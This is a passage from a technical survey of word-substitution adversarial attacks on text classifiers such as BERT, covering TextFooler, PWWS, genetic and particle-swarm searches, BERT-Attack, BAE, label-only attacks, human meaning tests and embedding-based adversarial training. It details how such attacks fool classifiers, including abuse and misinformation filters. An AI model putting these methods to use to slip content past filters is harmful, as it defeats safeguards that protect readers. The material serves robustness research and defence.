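Much of the attack's effect came from the ranking. When Jin and colleagues chose words at random but changed the same share of them, BERT kept 68.3% accuracy on MR instead of 11.5%, and 80.8% on AG's News instead of 12.5%. Removing the sentence-similarity check made less difference, lowering accuracy on MR from 11.5% to 6.2%, but it let in odd replacements, such as "diction" for "expressive".

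Texts altered to fool one model often failed to fool another. On IMDB, models correctly classified 75% to 90% of the reviews that had fooled a different model. DeepWordBug's misspellings transferred much better between word-level models. Unlike a misspelling, a synonym is in most models' vocabularies, and each model learns its own weight for it.

Jin and colleagues also added TextFooler's altered texts to the training data, retrained BERT and attacked it again. Accuracy under attack rose from 11.5% to 18.7% on MR and from 4.0% to 8.3% on SNLI.

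### Ranking words by their best replacement

A word can matter a great deal to a prediction and still be a poor target. If "terrific" is the only candidate for "great", TextFooler still starts with "great", although the replacement makes the model more confident in the right answer. Probability weighted word saliency, or PWWS, takes the replacement into account. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, first find the best replacement for every word, meaning the one that lowers the correct class's probability most. They then rank the words by

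$$H_i = \text{softmax}(S)_i \cdot \Delta P_i,$$

where $S_i$ is the word's replace-1 score, as in DeepWordBug, and $\Delta P_i$ is the fall in that probability with the best replacement. With "fine" on the list, $\Delta P$ for "great" is 0.457. With only "terrific", it is −0.051.

PWWS takes its candidates from WordNet, a large database of English synonyms. It can also replace a name, such as a place name, with the name of the same type that is most common in texts from other classes.

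Against a word-level CNN on IMDB, ranking by $S_i$ alone reduced accuracy from 86.6% to 9.6% and changed 14.4% of the words. PWWS reduced it to 5.5% and changed only 3.8% of the words. PWWS needs more queries, since the attacker has to test every candidate for every word before making the first change.

### Searching for combinations

In the invented classifier, a greedy search works as well as an exhaustive one because the best replacement for each word doesn't depend on the other words. In BERT, the effect of a replacement depends on the surrounding words, so a greedy search can miss two changes that work together when neither works alone.

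The genetic attack by Alzantot and colleagues explores such combinations by keeping 60 altered versions of a text. To alter a version, it picks a word at random, favouring words with many close neighbours. It finds the eight nearest neighbours of that word, uses a language model to keep the four that best fit the context, and inserts the one that most raises the probability of the wrong class. To combine two versions, it takes each word from one or the other at random. The attack runs for up to 20 generations.

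Alzantot and colleagues tested their population-based attack on an LSTM with IMDB reviews of up to 100 words. It succeeded on 97% of the reviews and changed 14.7% of the words on average. A greedy version that made the same kind of replacements without a population succeeded on 52% and changed 19%. In one example, the model rated a review that called the acting and plot "terrible" 78% negative. After the attack replaced "terrible" with "horrific" and changed some other words, the model rated the review 60% positive.

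*Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* (Zang, Qi and colleagues, 2019) uses particle swarm optimisation to choose word substitutions. Each particle is an altered text, and the algorithm records the best version each particle has reached. In every round, it can copy words into a particle from that particle's own best version and from the best version in the whole swarm. Early rounds favour the particle's own best, which spreads the search out, and later rounds favour the shared best. Random replacements add variety, but become less likely as a text moves further from the original.

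Zang and colleagues also changed the candidate list, using HowNet, a database that describes words with about 2,000 basic units of meaning called sememes. One word can replace another if a sense of each has the same sememes. This gave about 14 candidates per word on IMDB, compared with 3.6 from WordNet and 3.4 from the genetic attack's method. They found no substitutes for "pie" in WordNet, but HowNet gave them "cheese", "cake", "chocolate" and dozens of other foods. Such a swap changes what the sentence is about but usually doesn't change the sentiment of a film review.

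By mixing candidate lists and search methods, Zang and colleagues could measure the effect of each. These are success rates against BERT, with changes limited to 25% of the words:

| Candidates and search | IMDB | SST-2 | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic attack's candidates, greedy search | 62.5% | 56.2% | 42.4% |
| WordNet, greedy search (PWWS) | 73.0% | 64.6% | 52.7% |
| HowNet, greedy search | 80.5% | 74.8% | 66.3% |
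| WordNet, particle swarm | 96.2% | 80.9% | 62.6% |
| HowNet, particle swarm | 98.7% | 91.2% | 78.9% |

On IMDB, replacing PWWS's greedy search with a particle swarm added 23 points, and replacing its candidate words with HowNet's longer list added 8. On SNLI, where the sentences are much shorter, the particle swarm added 10 points and HowNet's list added 14. A good search can make up for a short list in a long review, which has many places to make a change, but a short sentence has few combinations to search, so the list matters more.

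An attacker can also lengthen the list of substitutes by loosening its limits, but the extra words are often worse substitutes. Zang and colleagues did this with the genetic attack and raised its success rate against BERT on SST-2 from 66.2% to 83.5%. However, the share of successful adversarial texts that people judged to have kept their correct label fell from 74.5% to 56.5%.

### Asking BERT for candidates

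Word vectors ignore context. Jin and colleagues give the example of TextFooler changing "one man shows the ransom money" to "one man testify the ransom money", because "testify" is close to another sense of "show". A masked language model such as BERT, which was originally trained partly to predict hidden words from the words around them, can suggest words that suit the sentence.

Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *BERT-ATTACK*, ran an ordinary BERT on the whole sentence and took its most likely words at each position as candidate replacements. They left the original word visible because, with "cat" hidden in "I like the cat", BERT could just as well suggest "dog". This also means that one run of BERT gives candidates for every position. BERT doesn't separate synonyms from antonyms, so for sentiment tasks they used a dictionary to remove antonyms.

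On AG's News, BERT-Attack reduced a BERT classifier's accuracy from 94.2% to 10.6%, changing 15.4% of the words with 213 queries. TextFooler reduced it to 12.5%, changing 22.0% of the words with 357 queries, and the genetic attack reduced it to 51%, changing 16.9% with 3,495 queries. The order in which BERT-Attack chose words to replace mattered less than in Jin and colleagues' test. On MultiNLI, another dataset of sentence pairs, accuracy fell to 7.9% with BERT-Attack's usual order and to 20.2% when the words were chosen at random. But in this test the random version could compensate by changing more words, 12.2% instead of 8.8%.

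BAE (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) hides the word it will replace and uses BERT to fill the gap. For "the food was good", BERT may produce "bad" in place of "good", so BAE uses a sentence-similarity check with a cut-off of 0.8 to remove such candidates. BAE can also insert a new word next to an existing one. Replacing words alone was weaker than TextFooler against BERT on six of seven datasets. Garg and Ramakrishnan suggest that this may be because the classifier started out as the same model that generated the replacements, so they may have had little effect on it.

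Insertion made BAE much stronger. On MR, BERT's accuracy under attack was 44.1% when BAE could only replace words and 19.2% when it could replace a word and then insert another beside it, compared with 30.7% under TextFooler. In one case, the classifier's prediction changed from positive to negative after BAE inserted "lovely", "platform" and "pleasant" into a sentence praising a film.

### Comparing the attacks

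Published results are hard to compare because each team trained its own target models and set its own limits. In *Minimizing Queries, Maximizing Impact*, Enhos, Wein and Alfeld (2025) ran several of the attacks against a single BERT model trained on 1,000 IMDB reviews. The last three columns give their results, which don't include the genetic attack because they did not test it.

| Attack | Order of words | Candidates | Search | Success rate | Words changed | Queries |
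|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Effect of deletion | Synonym-adjusted vectors | Greedy | 99.0% | 14.1% | 107 |
| PWWS | Effect of removal and of best replacement | WordNet and names | Greedy | 97.4% | 7.4% | 1,439 |
| Genetic attack | Random | Synonym-adjusted vectors, checked for context | Genetic | – | – | – |
| Particle swarm | Random | HowNet | Particle swarm | 100% | 8.1% | 104,624 |
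| BERT-Attack | Effect of masking | BERT, word visible | Greedy | 99.6% | 4.2% | 787 |
| BAE | Effect of deletion | BERT, word hidden | Greedy | 55.3% | 3.0% | 805 |

The particle swarm attack succeeded every time, but it took more than 100,000 queries per review, which the owner of an online service would probably notice. The 107 queries reported for TextFooler look too low, because ranking the words alone takes one query per word and IMDB reviews average 215 words. Jin and colleagues counted 1,134 queries on the same dataset. Enhos and colleagues may have used shorter reviews or counted queries differently.

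New attacks are not always compared with the strongest earlier ones. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, 2026) introduced GAversary, which combines a genetic search with replacement words that suit the context. It hides a word, estimates the missing word's vector from up to four words on each side, and takes the words nearest to that vector as candidates. It does not filter candidates by part of speech or similarity.

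GAversary reduced BERT's accuracy on MR from 84.2% to 19.5%, compared with 36.5% for BAE and 59.8% for A2T, an attack designed to be fast enough for adversarial training. It changed 20.7% of the words, compared with 13.7% for BAE, and used about twice as many queries. On AG's News, it only reduced accuracy from 95.1% to 73.2%. Singh and colleagues did not compare GAversary with TextFooler, which seven years earlier had reduced BERT's accuracy to 11.5% on MR and 12.5% on AG's News. The models and filters differed, but the results give no reason to think GAversary is the stronger attack.

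Some of its replacements also make a news item factually wrong. It turned "Congress" into "Senate", and all three attacks tended to replace names, for instance swapping Melbourne for another Australian city. The topic stays the same, so the classifier's new answer is still a mistake.

### Attacking with only the label

All of these attacks need confidence scores. Many services return only the predicted class, and a large language model told to answer "positive" or "negative" may return only that word.

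Because a label gives no guidance until it flips, label-only attacks start from a text that the model already misclassifies. Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2020), in *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting*, gave an early version, which replaces random words with synonyms until the answer is wrong and then uses a genetic algorithm to bring the text closer to the original. *HQA-Attack* (2024) divides the return journey into two steps:

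1. Put original words back, as long as the model still gives the wrong answer.
2. Exchange the remaining replacements for words that make the text more similar to the original, again requiring a wrong answer each time.

The attacker can compute the similarity without querying the target. The search can therefore use similarity as the score to improve, and the attacker queries the target only to check that each new text is still misclassified.

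Suppose the random start turns "a great film" into "a fine movie". "Movie" isn't in the invented classifier's dictionary, so the logit is −0.7 and the classifier predicts "negative". Restoring "film" raises the logit to −0.4, which is still negative, so the attacker keeps that change. Restoring "great" as well would raise it to 1.8 and make the prediction correct, so the attacker leaves "fine" in place. The result, "a fine film", is the same text TextFooler produces, but the attacker found it without seeing any probabilities.

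Later versions try to get more from each query. *TextHacker* (2022) learns about the model from its earlier attempts. *LBA* (2026), built for attackers with small query budgets, keeps the random start for speed, then improves the text by sampling. None of these methods uses confidence scores, so hiding the scores or making them uninformative doesn't block them.

### Fewer words and fewer queries

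Many successful attacks need only one replacement. In Xu and colleagues' tests on BERT, 49% of the MR texts that fooled the model after a TextFooler attack differed from the original by a single word, compared with 17% on AG's News. The same words also kept appearing. Inserting "online", for example, repeatedly made the model mistake business news for technology news.

Xu and colleagues define the flip capability of a word $w$ as

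$$\kappa(w) = \frac{\text{texts whose prediction changes when } w \text{ replaces one of their words}}{\text{all correctly classified training texts}}.$$

Testing every word in BERT's vocabulary in every position took 197 hours of GPU time for AG's News and 115 for MR. On AG's News, 95% of the words could flip the classification of at least 6.5% of the texts. On MR, 95% could flip at least 12.4%. These figures overstate the weakness because $\kappa$ includes substitutions that change a text's meaning. Replacing "great" with "terrible" counts as a flip, even though the model is right to change its answer.

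Xu and colleagues' attack, SP-Attack, tries the 50 words with the highest estimated flip capability in every position of a new text. It adds the missing checks by selecting for similar meaning and fluent wording. By changing one word, it succeeded on 82.7% of AG's News texts and 93.5% of MR texts, while TextFooler, which could change several, succeeded on 65.2% and 72.4%. SP-Attack isn't purely black-box, because estimating flip capability quickly requires gradients. But anyone can use the finished list, and Xu and colleagues describe a scenario in which an insider works it out and leaks it. Retraining BERT on single-word changes reduced SP-Attack's success rate to 33.7% on AG's News and 61.8% on MR.

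Enhos and colleagues also prepared most of their attack in advance. They took 200 common words from IMDB reviews, attacked 100 reviews containing each one, and recorded which replacements flipped the prediction. They scored each replacement by how far it lowered the model's confidence, how often it worked, how well it kept the meaning, and how much they estimated it contributed to the prediction. One high-scoring replacement changes "brilliant" to "brainy" in positive reviews. To attack a new review, the program applies the best replacements until the prediction flips, then undoes any that weren't needed.

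This attack succeeded on 99.7% of reviews with an average of 27.5 queries, not counting those used to build the dictionary. An attacker who builds the dictionary on the target model has to send it those queries too. But when Enhos and colleagues built the dictionary on a similar model instead, the attack on the target still succeeded on 99.3% of reviews with 30 queries each. The similarity matters because the best replacements for a given word differed between BERT, a CNN and a recurrent network.

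## Human tests of whether substituted text keeps its meaning

Published success rates for word substitution mostly rely on automatic similarity checks, and in the early attack papers, very few readers judged whether the altered texts had kept their meaning or label. For TextFooler, Jin and colleagues had two judges per task rate each altered sentence as similar to the original, ambiguous or dissimilar. Later studies, with more readers and more specific questions, found that most substitutions change a text's meaning but far fewer change its label.

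### Raising the thresholds until readers agree

Morris and colleagues thought "similar" was the wrong word, because people may call two sentences similar if they differ by only one word, even when their meanings differ. They showed crowdworkers the original and altered texts side by side, with the differences highlighted. The workers rated the statement "The changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They rated 100 successful adversarial texts for each combination of attack and dataset, and each text got ten ratings.

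TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack's 2.70, both below 4, the rating for "agree". In one film review, TextFooler changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The classifier changed its answer from positive to negative, which was arguably correct because the new wording is less favorable.

Morris and colleagues then looked for thresholds that readers would accept. Ratings of word pairs led them to require a cosine similarity of 0.9 between the vectors of the old and new word, where TextFooler had required 0.5 in their tests. With that fixed, they generated texts at five cut-offs for sentence similarity and had people rate 100 texts at each. At 0.98, readers on average agreed that the meaning was preserved. They also added a grammar checker but kept TextFooler's search. These are the results against BERT:

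| Dataset | Meaning score, before → after | Attack success rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.41 → 4.06 | 85.0% → 13.9% |
| Yelp | 3.05 → 3.94 | 93.2% → 5.3% |
| MR | 3.37 → 4.18 | 86.6% → 10.6% |
| SNLI | not rated | 94.5% → 7.2% |
| MultiNLI | not rated | 95.1% → 14.8% |

The word threshold lowered the attack's success rate on MR the most. Without it, the rate went back up to 52.9%, compared with 28.7% without the sentence threshold and 11.6% without the grammar checker.

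The lower figures probably understate how many valid attacks exist, because a threshold strict enough to satisfy readers on average also rejects some good substitutes, such as "fine" for "great" in the invented classifier example.

### Meaning and label are different tests

In a second study, *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) had people judge one substitution at a time. They took 100 substitutions from each of four attacks and showed each one in a fragment of about 11 words, with the changed word highlighted. Five crowdworkers rated the statement "In general, the change preserves the meaning of the text fragment" from 1 to 7. For another 100 substitutions per attack, ten workers saw only the original word and its replacement. The researchers counted a substitution as valid if its average rating reached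 5, "somewhat agree".

An attack usually changes several words, and Hauser and colleagues called the whole text valid only if every change in it was. They estimated the share of valid texts as

$$p(\text{valid}) \approx \sum_i p(i)\, q^i,$$

where $p(i)$ is the share of texts with $i$ changed words and $q$ is the share of single changes that readers accepted. For TextFooler, $q$ was 24%. At that rate, about 6% of texts with two changes are valid and about 1% of texts with three. Across the four attacks, the formula gives between 1% and 4%, which is the basis for their claim that 96% to 99% of successful attacks don't preserve meaning.

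No one rated those whole texts, so the claim depends on treating the changes in a text as independent. If good substitutions tend to occur together in the same texts, the true share is higher. Hauser and colleagues expect it to be lower, because they think readers become harder to satisfy as more words change.

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, asked about the label directly. Their 378 participants read reviews of up to 50 words, some original and some altered by one of nine attacks, and marked each as positive or negative. They chose the correct label for 88.8% of the originals and 71.9% of the altered texts. Four of the attacks appear in both studies:

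| Attack | Single changes that keep the meaning (Hauser and colleagues) | Texts given the correct label (Dyrmishi and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 24% | 85.9% |
| PWWS | 13% | 74.8% |
| BERT-Attack | 7% | 71.1% |
| BAE | 3% | 55.4% |

The two studies rank the attacks in the same order, but they support very different conclusions about TextFooler. Readers labelled its texts about as accurately as the originals, with no statistically significant difference, while their accuracy on BAE's texts was close to chance. A substitution can fail the first test by changing the meaning, yet pass the second by preserving the label. Replacing "great" with "fine" might do this, because the praise is weaker but the review is still positive.

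Participants also often spotted the altered texts. They thought a computer had altered 60.3% of them, compared with 21.4% of the originals. When they knew how many words had changed, they picked out about half of the changed words.

Longer texts may keep their labels better because readers have more unaltered sentences to judge from. *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2020) reports that human accuracy on altered IMDB reviews was only 2% lower than on the originals.

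*Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) presents a test set made from 14 kinds of adversarial text. For the automatic word and sentence attacks, automatic rules first removed 60% to 80% of the texts, mostly for failing to fool two other models or for changing more than 15% of the words. Five annotators then checked each remaining text, which was kept only if at least four of them chose the original label. They rejected roughly half. On SST-2, the two steps together reduced TextFooler's success rate from 95.4% to 9.0%. The paper's summary overstates what the annotators found when it says that around 90% of the adversarial texts change the meaning or mislead people, because most of the texts were removed before anyone read them.

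### Why automatic filters let bad substitutes through

Ordinary word vectors place antonyms close together, because words like "good" and "bad" appear in similar sentences. TextFooler's synonym-adjusted vectors largely fix this. In *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, Chiang and Lee (2022) tested how well similarity between these vectors separates true synonyms from other words, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The score was 0.98 for antonyms but only 0.63 for synonyms of the wrong sense. For other forms of the same word, such as a different verb tense, it was 0.43, which is below chance, so a higher similarity threshold favours those forms over real synonyms.

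Attacks that take their candidates from BERT usually rely on a sentence encoder to check that the meaning is kept. Chiang and Lee replaced words in news items with synonyms or antonyms and found that the encoder's similarity score fell by nearly the same amount either way. Even with up to ten random common words swapped in, the score stayed at roughly 0.8 or higher, while attacks often set their cut-off at about 0.85 or lower. The score stays high because the encoder represents the whole passage as one vector, and most of the passage hasn't changed. Most encoders also aren't trained to tell apart sentences that share nearly all their words. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) attacks the encoder itself by replacing words with antonyms while keeping the similarity score as high as possible.

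Attacks make the problem worse because they search for words that change the prediction, and an antonym is likely to do so. BAE had the strictest sentence-similarity cut-off of the four attacks Hauser and colleagues tested, at 0.936, but received the lowest human ratings. The problem persists in recent work. *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025), which tests attacks on AI-written peer reviews, includes an example in which BERT-Attack changes "implicit relation discovery" to "explicit relation discovery".

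Hauser and colleagues also confirmed that TextFooler's sentence check compares each new version with the previous one, as its pseudocode suggested. When they made it compare with the original instead, at the same threshold, the attack's success rate against BERT fell from 85.0% to 25.0% on AG's News and from 90.5% to 49.2% on Yelp.

Substitutes from a dictionary of synonyms can also change the meaning, because many words have several senses. In Chiang and Lee's example, "I highly recommend it", WordNet offers "commend" for the right sense of "recommend" and "urge" for another. They checked 26,600 substitutions that PWWS had made in news items and found that about 20% were synonyms in the right sense, while 75% belonged to a different sense. This may explain why PWWS's average rating in Hauser and colleagues' study fell from 3.83 when workers saw only the two words to 2.70 when they saw the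 context.

Chiang and Lee used WordNet rather than human raters. They apply a strict standard, treating any word that WordNet doesn't list as a synonym as very unlikely to preserve the meaning. By that standard, a list of 30 candidates from TextFooler's vectors contains on average 0.2 synonyms in the right sense, though some of the other words could still be acceptable in a particular sentence.

Grammar checkers also miss many errors. When Chiang and Lee put an average of 4.4 verbs per sentence into the wrong form, the checker that Morris and colleagues had used found about one error per sentence. The stricter version of TextFooler could therefore produce no grammatical errors that this checker detected, even though Chiang and Lee found that it often used wrong verb forms.

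Some of its texts are still genuine classifier errors. One reviewer advises readers to "skip the film" and buy the soundtrack. Changing "film" to "films" made BERT classify the review as positive.

### Language models as writers and judges

A large language model can use context, so it should be less likely to pick a synonym for the wrong sense of a word. In *Generating Valid and Natural Adversarial Examples with Large Language Models* (2023), people and GPT-4 both rated a language model's substitutions above those of earlier attacks. *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (2024) compares a rephrasing attack with an older method on 350 texts. Annotators thought the rephrasings preserved meaning better in all four tasks, although the older method's changes to fact-checked claims read more naturally. Such a comparison shows which attack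 preserves meaning better, but both versions could still have changed it.

*Q-FAKER* (2025) evaluates the label, meaning and naturalness of the text separately and reports good results for its language-model attack, but it used only four evaluators.

Researchers also use language models in place of human judges. In *LBA*, GPT-4o classified 91.5% of the original film-review sentences correctly, but judged that only 61% to 66% kept their label after attacks that use only the attacked model's answer. For three of these attacks on AG's News, the figure was 76% to 82%. This is weaker evidence than a test with human readers because the altered words may also mislead GPT-4o.

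### Attackers who only need the message to get through

*Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?* (2022) argues that real attackers have no reason to hide their changes. Someone posting abuse wants to convey the insult and get past the filter, and clumsy wording doesn't prevent either. Morris and colleagues mention a similar case in which people who download an illegally shared document know someone has altered it but don't mind as long as they can read it.

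This is a good argument against requiring perfect grammar or unnoticeable changes. It also makes TextFooler look more dangerous than the strictest tests suggest, since readers could usually still tell whether the reviews it altered were positive or negative. The argument is weaker for phishing emails, where odd wording can make the reader suspicious, and it doesn't justify changing the message itself.

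In a 2024 contest on misinformation classifiers (Przybyła, Wu and colleagues, 2024, *Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 6*), at least two annotators compared each altered text with its original, and a third settled disagreements (CheckThat! Lab, *CLEF2024 InCrediblAE Manual Evaluation Dataset*). One team (Lewoniewski, Stolarski and colleagues, 2024, *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024*) had automatic similarity scores of 0.68 to 0.86, but the annotators found that only 11% of its texts kept their meaning.

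When Lewoniewski and colleagues examined a sample of their own altered texts, about half contained new false information, such as a "professional athlete" who had become a "professional maid". About a quarter reversed the original claim, as when "Grease did not have a soundtrack" became "Grease did include a soundtrack". A propagandist spreading the first claim would gain nothing by getting the second past a filter. The researchers point out that their texts averaged six sentences, so one altered sentence could leave most of a longer message intact.

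### How the definition changes the success rate

An attack's success rate depends heavily on what counts as success. TextFooler fooled BERT on 90.5% of Yelp reviews in Hauser and colleagues' tests. If an attack counts only when readers still choose the correct label, Dyrmishi and colleagues' figure of 85.9% would reduce this to about 78%. If every substitution must preserve the meaning, Hauser and colleagues' estimate of 4% would reduce it to less than 4%. The two studies used different texts and models, so both results are rough, but the gap between them is far too large to be explained by this imprecision.

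*Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2022) proposes reporting, alongside the usual success rate, a "real" success rate, which counts only the texts people judge to have kept their meaning. For a spam or abuse filter, testing whether the message still works would be closer to what the attacker needs.

### Training on texts whose labels may be wrong

Adversarial data augmentation gives each altered text the label of its original. A model trained on the "sappy motorbike" review would learn to treat "baffling" and "sappy" as praise. In the min-max formula, the set $S(x)$ would contain a text whose correct label is no longer $y$, and the model could achieve a low loss on that text only by misclassifying it. The same mistake would raise accuracy under attack, which is also measured against the original label. Some of a measured gain in robustness could then come from the model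 learning to ignore words that should affect its prediction.

Morris and colleagues compared training BERT on adversarial texts from the original TextFooler and from the stricter version. From the 9,595 training sentences in MR, the original produced 7,382 adversarial texts and the stricter version produced 825. Adding the original's texts to the training data slightly lowered BERT's accuracy on unaltered text, while adding the stricter version's texts slightly raised it. Bad labels could explain this, but so could the difference in size between the two sets.

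Neither set made BERT significantly more robust on average over five training runs, although Jin and colleagues had reported a gain on the same dataset. Robustness varied a lot from run to run, and Morris and colleagues suggest that Jin and colleagues may have trained only one model and happened to see an improvement.

Hauser and colleagues added more than 100,000 TextFooler texts to the training data for each of two datasets. TextFooler's success rate fell from 85.0% to 56.2% on AG's News but rose from 90.5% to 95.1% on Yelp. They suggest that Yelp reviews are easier to attack, so the altered texts contained fewer changes and the model learned less from them. Another possible reason is that more of the altered Yelp texts had wrong labels, because swapping a few words is more likely to change a review's sentiment than a news item's topic. Hauser and colleagues did not check the labels of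 their training texts, so it is unclear which explanation is right.

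## Adversarial training on word vectors, from Miyato and colleagues to FreeLB

Adversarial texts are slow to generate, and some end up in the training data with the wrong label. In *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016) left each text unchanged and added a small vector, chosen to raise the model's loss, to the embedding of every word, so they did not have to search for replacement words. This made their classifiers more accurate on ordinary text, and later methods such as FreeLB extended the approach to BERT and related models. It is less clear that this training stops attackers, who have to submit real words.

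### One step along the gradient

The method comes from work on images. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) argues that neural networks behave almost linearly, so a single gradient is enough to find a change that causes an error. One network misclassified 89.4% of the images altered this way. For text, the method changes word embeddings, because words themselves can't be shifted slightly as pixels can.

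Let $s$ be the embeddings of a text joined into one long vector, and let $g = \nabla_s L(\theta, s, y)$ be the gradient of the loss. For a small perturbation $r$,

$$L(\theta, s + r, y) \approx L(\theta, s, y) + g \cdot r.$$

The perturbation may have any direction but a length of at most $\varepsilon$, so $s + r$ lies in a ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around $s$. The product $g \cdot r$ is largest when $r$ points the same way as $g$ and uses its full length:

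$$r_{\text{adv}} = \varepsilon \, \frac{g}{\lVert g \rVert_2}$$

The loss then rises by about $\varepsilon \lVert g \rVert_2$. At every training step, Miyato and colleagues computed this perturbation for the current parameters and minimised the sum of the ordinary loss and the loss on the perturbed embeddings.

In the invented classifier, the gradient for "great" points along (−3, 1). Moving the vector of "great" by 0.57 in that direction takes it from (1.0, 0.5) to about (0.46, 0.68) and lowers the logit of "a great film" from 1.8 to zero. The direction is exactly right because the logit is linear in the embeddings, but the linear approximation still underestimates the loss, giving 0.41 when the actual value is 0.69. In an LSTM, the gradient also changes direction as the vector moves, so one step may miss the worst point in the ball.

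A model could make these perturbations harmless without becoming any more robust. If the invented classifier's embeddings were ten times as long and its weights a tenth as large, its predictions would stay the same, but flipping "a great film" would take a step of 5.7 instead of 0.57. To rule this out, Miyato and colleagues normalised the embeddings:

$$\bar{v}_k = \frac{v_k - \mathrm{E}(v)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(v)}}$$

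Normalization uses the mean and variance of the embeddings over the vocabulary, with each word weighted by its frequency in the training texts. Scaling up every embedding then has no effect, so a perturbation of length $\varepsilon$ keeps its relative size.

### Replacing the label with the model's own prediction

The perturbation $r_{\text{adv}}$ depends on the correct label, so it can't be computed for unlabelled text. Virtual adversarial training, which Miyato, Maeda and colleagues present in general form in *Virtual Adversarial Training* (2017), compares the model's prediction before and after the perturbation instead. The extra loss is

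$$\mathrm{KL}\left[\, p(\cdot \mid s; \hat\theta) \,\Vert\, p(\cdot \mid s + r; \theta) \,\right],$$

where $\hat\theta$ is a fixed copy of the current parameters. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. If the model gives an unlabelled review a 0.858 probability of being positive, this loss pushes it to give nearly the same probability after the perturbation, whether or not the review really is positive.

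The divergence has its minimum at $r = 0$, so its gradient there is zero and gives no direction in which to look for the worst $r$. Miyato and colleagues therefore added a tiny random vector $d$ first and computed the gradient at that point. Close to zero, the divergence is approximately $\tfrac{1}{2} r^\top H r$, where $H$ is its matrix of second derivatives, so its gradient at $d$ is approximately $Hd$. Multiplying by $H$ turns a random vector towards the direction in which the prediction changes fastest. They then scaled the result to length $\varepsilon$. In the invented classifier, one multiplication gives exactly the direction (3, −1) or its opposite. The method doesn't use the label, so it doesn't favour the direction that makes the answer wrong.

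### Error rates against noise

Miyato and colleagues trained LSTMs on five datasets. The table gives the error rates on unaltered test texts. Elec contains electronics reviews, RCV1 contains news articles, and DBpedia contains encyclopedia entries. Rotten Tomatoes is the set of film-review sentences that other studies call MR.

| Training | IMDB | Elec | RCV1 | Rotten Tomatoes | DBpedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
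| Ordinary | 7.39% | 6.24% | 7.40% | 17.9% | 0.90% |
| Random noise, labelled texts | 7.20% | – | – | – | 0.85% |
| Random noise, all texts | 6.78% | – | – | – | – |
| Adversarial | 6.21% | 5.61% | 7.12% | 16.8% | 0.79% |
| Virtual adversarial | 5.91% | 5.54% | 7.05% | 19.1% | 0.76% |
| Both | 6.09% | 5.40% | 6.97% | 16.6% | – |

Random noise helped much less than adversarial perturbations of labelled texts, because a random vector in a space with many dimensions is almost at right angles to the gradient. An average IMDB review has 239 words, each represented by 256 numbers, so its perturbation has about 61,000 dimensions. Typically only about 1/250 of a random vector's length lies along the gradient, so adding it barely changes the loss. Noise did better when training included the 50,000 unlabelled IMDB reviews. It then gave about 40% of virtual adversarial training's gain on that dataset,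 and the rest came from choosing the perturbation's direction.

Virtual adversarial training made the results worse on Rotten Tomatoes, which has fewer than 10,000 labelled training sentences. Miyato and colleagues had also trained on almost 8 million unlabelled film reviews from Amazon, and suspected that the loss on these reviews had outweighed the loss on the labelled sentences. But when Sato, Suzuki and colleagues reran the experiment with their own code for *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text* (2018), virtual adversarial training lowered the error on Rotten Tomatoes from 17.4% to 14.3%, so the failure isn't inherent to the method. They also reproduced the gains on IMDB.

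Adversarial training also changed the embeddings. "Bad" was the third-nearest word to "good" after ordinary training, but only the 19th-nearest after adversarial training. The training pushed the two words apart because a small perturbation could otherwise turn "good" into "bad" and reverse the meaning of a review.

### A ball of vectors and a list of words

Miyato and colleagues proposed their method "exclusively" as a regulariser, a way to stop a model from fitting its training data too closely. They did not intend it as a defence, because a perturbed embedding doesn't correspond to any word and an attacker presumably can't reach the embedding layer.

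The invented classifier shows how far apart the two kinds of attack can be. These are the results of changing the vector of "great" in "a great film":

| New vector | Distance from "great" | Logit |
|---|---|---|
| "terrific" (1.2, 0.6) | 0.22 | 2.3 |
| No word (0.46, 0.68) | 0.57 | 0 |
| "fine" (0.2, 0.3) | 0.82 | −0.4 |
| "film" (0.1, 0) | 1.03 | −0.4 |

A ball of radius 0.6 around "great" contains vectors that change the classifier's answer, but the only other word in it is "terrific", which makes the classifier more confident. The classifier can therefore fail inside the ball even when an attacker can't find a word there that works.

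A model can also classify correctly at every vector in the ball and still fail on a synonym outside it. Suppose training changes the constant in the logit formula from −1 to −0.9. The logit of "a great film" rises to 1.9, and moving the vector for "great" by 0.6 or less cannot bring it to zero. But "a fine film" still has a logit of −0.3, so an attacker can still flip the answer by replacing "great" with "fine", the nearest word that does so.

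Making the ball large enough to include "fine" creates other problems. The model would have to classify every vector within 0.82 of "great" correctly, and the worst of them lowers the logit to about −0.8, twice as far below zero as "fine" does. In real embeddings, a larger ball may also include words with a different meaning. In Miyato and colleagues' ordinary model, "bad" was closer to "good" than "excellent" or "fine" was, at least by cosine distance. A ball around "good" that included those synonyms would also have included "bad", and would have trained the model to classify it as positive.

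The limit usually applies to the whole text, which makes the mismatch worse. If all three words of "a great film" can move, the logit reaches zero when each moves by 0.19, for a total length of 0.33. An attacker who replaces words moves a few of them a long way and leaves the rest unchanged. With 13 replacements, about as many as TextFooler made in an average IMDB review, the total length is $\sqrt{13}$, or 3.6, times that of a single replacement of the same size, so a ball that covers one substitution may be far too small for a typical attack.

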